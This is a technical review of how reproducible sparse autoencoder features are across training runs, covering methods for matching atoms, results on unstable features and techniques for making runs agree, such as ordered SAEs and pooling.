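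Sill, Saadati and Benner (2015), in *Applying stability selection to consistently estimate sparse principal components*, warn that sparse PCA with a lasso penalty can select the wrong variables when there are many variables and few samples, which makes interpreting them misleading. Their method adds stability selection to sparse PCA. Variable selection can also be very unstable in regression. In *Variable selection for inferential models with relatively high-dimensional data*, one method selected 19 variables, of which only 3 were more than 90% stable, while another selected 3 variables, all more than 90% stable.

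### New data or a new random seed

Resampling tests how much a result depends on the sample, while rerunning with a new random seed keeps the same sample and tests whether the algorithm reaches the same solution from a different starting point. Sparse PCA can fail both tests. *Alternating Maximization* (2012) ran one algorithm from 1,000 random starting points on tables of random numbers with 2,048 columns. When a component could have only a few non-zero loadings, a few runs could easily all end at poor solutions. Tables of random numbers contain no true component, so the algorithm may do better on real data. The analyst can also keep the run that explains the most variance, but this is less useful for SAEs because runs with different features may reconstruct the activations about equally well.

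Most studies of SAE stability change only the seed and give every run the same activations in the same order. This isolates the effect of the starting point, but it probably overstates how reliably a feature would return in a full replication. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, also changed the data, training SAEs on Pythia-70M with text from two large collections, the Pile and Dolma. The average cosine similarity between matched atoms was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower for SAEs trained on different collections than for SAEs trained on the same one. *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (2021) applies the bootstrap to learned features by training on many resampled versions of a dataset and comparing the results.

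Features can look more stable than they are when SAEs are trained from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention a study that matched features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2. They learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the collection used in that study, had started from the same seed, so the matches may be partly due to the shared starting point.

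### Matching atoms between runs

The atoms of an SAE have no fixed order either, so comparing two runs requires deciding which atoms correspond. Nearly all studies use cosine similarity for this. Some look for the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Others match each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other run, so several atoms may be matched to the same one. The two rules can give different matches, as in this invented example, where atoms A and B come from one run and C and D from another.

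| | Atom C | Atom D |
|---|---|---|
| Atom A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Atom B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The best one-to-one matching pairs A with D and B with C, for a total of 1.1 and an average of 0.55. Nearest neighbours give 0.9 and 0.8, an average of 0.85. Paulo and Belrose tried both methods on trained SAEs and found that the choice matters much less there.

Researchers usually count two atoms as the same feature if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. That is far above chance, since the nearest of 16,384 random directions to a given atom in 768 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.14. But a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of almost 46°. In the earlier absorption example, the merged atom (p + c)/√2 has a cosine of 0.71 with the pure atom for c, so if one run learned "labrador" and another learned "dog and labrador" as a single direction, this rule would count them as the same feature.

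### Thirty per cent or eighty?

Paulo and Belrose match the features of two SAEs once by their atoms and once by the encoder directions that detect them, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs with 131,072 atoms on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and two with 32,768 atoms on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

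Some of these unshared features had convincing descriptions. One responded to definite articles and similar words in formal and legal text, and its description scored 0.91 in a detection test, but the feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.27. A feature can therefore have a good description and still not return in another run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

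Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that high consistency is achievable and that researchers should make it a priority. They trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. With a TopK SAE, the average similarity between matched atoms was 0.82, and on Gemma 2 2B it was 0.79. They also asked a language model to compare the descriptions of matched features on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs whose atoms had a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while the less similar groups averaged between 1.7 and 4.1.

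The two results conflict less than they seem to. An average similarity of 0.82 could come from 80% of the pairs at 0.95 and the rest at only 0.3. In Song and colleagues' own data, 17% of the pairs were below 0.58, so at least that many would fail the usual threshold even without the extra condition on the encoder. Their dictionary was also half the size of Paulo and Belrose's dictionary for Pythia and an eighth the size of the one for Llama. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls when the dictionary has more atoms or more of them are active at a time, but rises with longer training.

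Song and colleagues also chose each SAE's settings to maximize consistency. This allows a fair comparison between designs, but the results are close to the best each design can achieve and are less informative about SAEs chosen for other reasons. Their mathematical argument for TopK doesn't establish how consistent those SAEs would be, because it relies on the kind of uniqueness theorem that Hillar and Sommer proved, which requires exact reconstruction and far more samples than any dataset contains.

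Both studies found that common features return more reliably than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAE, average similarity was 0.51 for features active on fewer than about two in a million tokens and 0.96 for those active on more than 2.7%.

### Ninety-six runs of the same SAE

When a feature from one run is missing from a second, comparing the two runs cannot show whether it is usually missing. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the same TopK SAE 96 times on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, with 16,384 atoms and k = 64. For every feature in one run, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained an atom with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if this share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%.

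About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable, and the average feature reappeared in three-quarters of the runs. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it then levelled off and was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Early layers had more unstable features. In a comparison across models, 22% of the features in layer 4 of GPT-2 were unstable, compared with 3% in its layer 10. In layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, 0.5% were unstable.

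To find out how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features from the codes in one test and four times as many unstable features in another. They removed more unstable features because these were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing the unstable features still reduced the explained variance only slightly, while removing the stable ones reduced it much more. The same pattern appeared when they passed the altered reconstructions to GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token, so most of what the SAE contributes comes from features that return.

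Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. For example, an unstable feature might respond to words that start with "Tro", and a stable one to "no longer" and similar expressions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. When given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could tell stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy.

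Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, as Heap and colleagues had done for descriptions. Many features of the random network again had high description scores, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Stability therefore showed a difference between the trained and random networks that description scores did not. The cause of the drop is less clear. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, three times the number of atoms in the SAE, so if the random network mostly preserves the identity of tokens, different runs may have learned features for different tokens.

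### Stability and reconstruction

The activation rule had a large effect on stability, as these results for layer 7 of GPT-2 show. All the SAEs have 16,384 atoms.

| SAE | Active atoms per input | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
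| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 SAE has almost no unstable features, but it leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. One plausible reason for its stability is that an L1 penalty is usually lowest for one orientation of a group of atoms, whereas TopK restricts only how many are active. The JumpReLU SAE is evidence against a strict trade-off between stability and variance explained, because it explains as much variance with 93 active atoms as TopK does with 80 and has a third as many unstable features.

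Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more stable than TopK. Song and colleagues found the opposite, with an average similarity of only 0.47 for L1 on Pythia-160M. Dead atoms probably account for much of this. Nothing makes them end up in the same place in two runs, and Song and colleagues report many in their L1 SAE. If half the atoms were dead and had a chance similarity of 0.15, while the live ones had a similarity of 0.8, the average would be 0.475. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an extra loss term that revives dead atoms.

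### A rotation within part of the space

An unstable feature might be noise, or it might be one of many ways to describe something that every run finds. To tell which, Gerasimov and colleagues measured the size of the space that the unstable atoms span, using effective rank. This is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, scaled to sum to 1. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values in the ratio 9 to 1 give about 1.4.

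When equally large sets of atoms were compared, the unstable atoms had an effective rank of between 59% and 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, and the stable atoms about 80%. The main directions of the unstable atoms in one run also accounted well for the unstable atoms in other runs. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms in one run worked nearly as well on another. The unstable atoms from different runs therefore lie in much the same region, even though the individual atoms differ.

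However, an effective rank of 65% means this region has about 500 dimensions, and a random direction would have 65% of its squared length in a subspace of that size. Two runs would overlap considerably by chance, so the classifier is better evidence of a shared region than the overlap is.

Gerasimov and colleagues then built a synthetic example to test whether a shared subspace could cause this pattern. It has 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty point in general directions, and the other 20 all lie in one plane. Each activation is the sum of eight features. When they trained TopK SAEs from several seeds, the 80 general features returned almost every time and closely matched the true directions. The 20 in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself matched across runs much better than chance.

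This is the rotation ambiguity confined to one plane. An SAE can rotate its atoms within the plane and still reconstruct the points there, without affecting the other 80 features. The same ambiguity arises in PCA when two principal components have equal variances. Bhalla and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for curved concepts.

The ambiguity in this example comes from the SAE more than from the data. On average, 1.6 of the eight features in an activation lie in the plane, but 34% of activations have exactly one feature there, and these reveal its true direction. Gerasimov and colleagues used this fact by taking activations in which only one unstable atom was active, adding the reconstruction error back to that atom's direction, and clustering the results. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's atoms were. But the procedure requires knowing how many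 such features exist, and using the new directions in the SAE did not improve its reconstructions.

The synthetic example shows that a low-dimensional subspace can make features unstable, but not that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way.

### Crowded features return more often

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that features with close neighbours were more likely to return. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 atoms on Pythia-70M from three seeds, and measured crowding as an atom's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. They had expected features in crowded regions to be the least stable, as one might if instability came from atoms sharing too few dimensions.

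Crowding was also the best single predictor of stability. Given a random stable feature and a random unstable one, it ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with 61% for how often a feature is active. Combining six such measurements, all from a single run, raised this to 87%. A researcher could therefore estimate which features are stable without training the SAE again, although the prediction rule has to be fitted once on several runs. The rule worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 it did worse than chance until Lim and colleagues rescaled the measurements.

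Crowded features return as the same features when the method is run again. Because a crowded feature could appear to return only because the other run has many atoms nearby, Lim and colleagues compared when the matched features were active. The median correlation between their activity was 0.90, while for the second-nearest atom it was at most 0.03. In the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, the agreement was higher, at 0.95.

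This is strong evidence against the idea that crowding only makes features appear stable, but it does not test what Gerasimov and colleagues claim about the features that fail to return. Crowding describes an atom's ten nearest neighbours, while effective rank describes a large set of atoms. Atoms can be far from their neighbours and still all lie in the same subspace. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts, while isolated atoms may be left over from the starting point. Together, the studies suggest that instability has more than one cause.

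The share of stable features was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3.4% at k = 256. Many atoms in the k = 256 SAE were dead, but only about 16% of the live ones were stable. The layer has 512 dimensions, so this SAE could use half as many atoms as dimensions for every input. At that level, sparsity constrains the solution very little. The 64% is not directly comparable with the 52% that Gerasimov and colleagues found, because there were only three runs here, and a feature counted as stable if it appeared in both of the other runs. A feature that returns 80% of the time would pass that test 64% of the time, but would almost certainly fail if it had to appear in 95 other runs.

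### Making the runs agree

*Archetypal SAEs*, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 for vision models, tie each atom to typical points in the data, which limits where the atoms can end up. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text activations but could not get competitive reconstructions.

Wang and colleagues borrow the ordering of PCA in their *Ordered SAEs*. Suppose two components have variances of 2 and 1. Rotating them by 45° leaves the joint reconstruction unchanged, but the first one alone now captures 1.5 instead of 2. A loss that also requires the first component to reconstruct well by itself therefore determines the axes. Oren Rippel and colleagues showed in 2014 that a linear autoencoder with perpendicular atoms recovers the PCA components in order if it is trained to reconstruct the data from the first atom alone, from the first two, and so on. Wang and colleagues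 apply the same loss to a TopK SAE, which gives a Matryoshka SAE in which each group adds a single atom.

For sparse autoencoders trained to learn their atoms in order, there is a proof that the best solution recovers the true atoms in order of frequency, assuming exactly sparse data and a dictionary with unique codes. The result about order also seems to require features of similar strength. If features are perpendicular, one of strength 2 that is active on 5% of inputs reduces the average squared error by 0.2, twice as much as one of strength 1 that is active on 10%, so the rarer one should come first. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 atoms, the early atoms, which capture the most important features, were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the later ones were less stable and the overall average was lower. Ordering also increases the compute needed for training.

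*Weight regularisation* adds a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tested it on TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, using the strict matching of Paulo and Belrose. The penalty raised the share of live features common across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. Among features with a valid description, it also raised the steering success rate from 6.3% to 13.0%.

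However, the penalty killed about 90% of the atoms. At k = 40 it left 1,699 of 16,384, and 35% of those is about 600 shared features, compared with at most 330 without the penalty. The number of shared features therefore rose, but by much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 atoms would learn similar features, but they did not train one for comparison. The unregularised SAEs were also unusually unstable. Fewer than 10% of their atoms had a match above 0.7, while Lim and colleagues found 64% of features stable in the same layer of the same model.

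*Pooling* is the approach most similar to stability selection. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the atoms from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Its average description score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, and its single-feature sparse probing score from 0.656 to 0.673. By Chanin's estimates of the noise in these tests, only the gain in description score is large enough to trust.

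Pooling has the best results of the four on language models, because it improves stability and leaves reconstruction almost as good. It requires training several SAEs to produce one, although a modest number was enough. During the brief training, some of the selected features also drifted towards directions that return less often, so unstable directions seem to help somewhat with reconstruction, even if each contributes little.

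### What agreement between runs proves

A method can be perfectly stable and still return the wrong features. PCA gives the same components every time when their variances differ, but it did not recover the sparse components that Park and colleagues used to build their table. A layer's neurons are also the same whichever seed is used to train an SAE, but many of them are polysemantic.

Wang and colleagues' synthetic data show how runs can repeat an error. They generated activations from 100 known features in 80 dimensions and measured how closely each run's atoms matched the true features and the atoms of other runs.

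| SAE | Average similarity to other runs | Average similarity to the true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The TopK runs resembled each other more than they resembled the truth, so part of their agreement consisted of shared mistakes. In Song and colleagues' own synthetic experiments, agreement between runs had been a lower bound on how well an SAE recovered the true features. This example shows that the bound does not hold in general. (The ordered SAE behaves as one would expect if the errors were mostly independent, since 0.81 × 0.81 is about 0.66.)

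The same concern applies to the L1 SAE that was so stable on GPT-2. An L1 penalty favours merging "labrador" with "dog" from every starting point. Choosing k by stability carries a similar risk. Song and colleagues tried values of k from 20 to 640 on Pythia-160M, and the TopK SAE was most consistent at 20, the smallest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that when L0 is too small, atoms mix features that occur together. Those correlations are in the data, so every run may learn similar mixtures.

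Agreement is also weaker evidence if the training encourages it. Luke Marks and colleagues train several SAEs at once with an objective that favors similar features. This may well produce better features, but agreement between the SAEs is no longer an independent check.

Runs can disagree even when each one finds nearly all the true features, so disagreement does not prove that the features are wrong. Song and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 160 atoms on data with 80 true features. The best 80 atoms matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77 because each run used its spare atoms differently.
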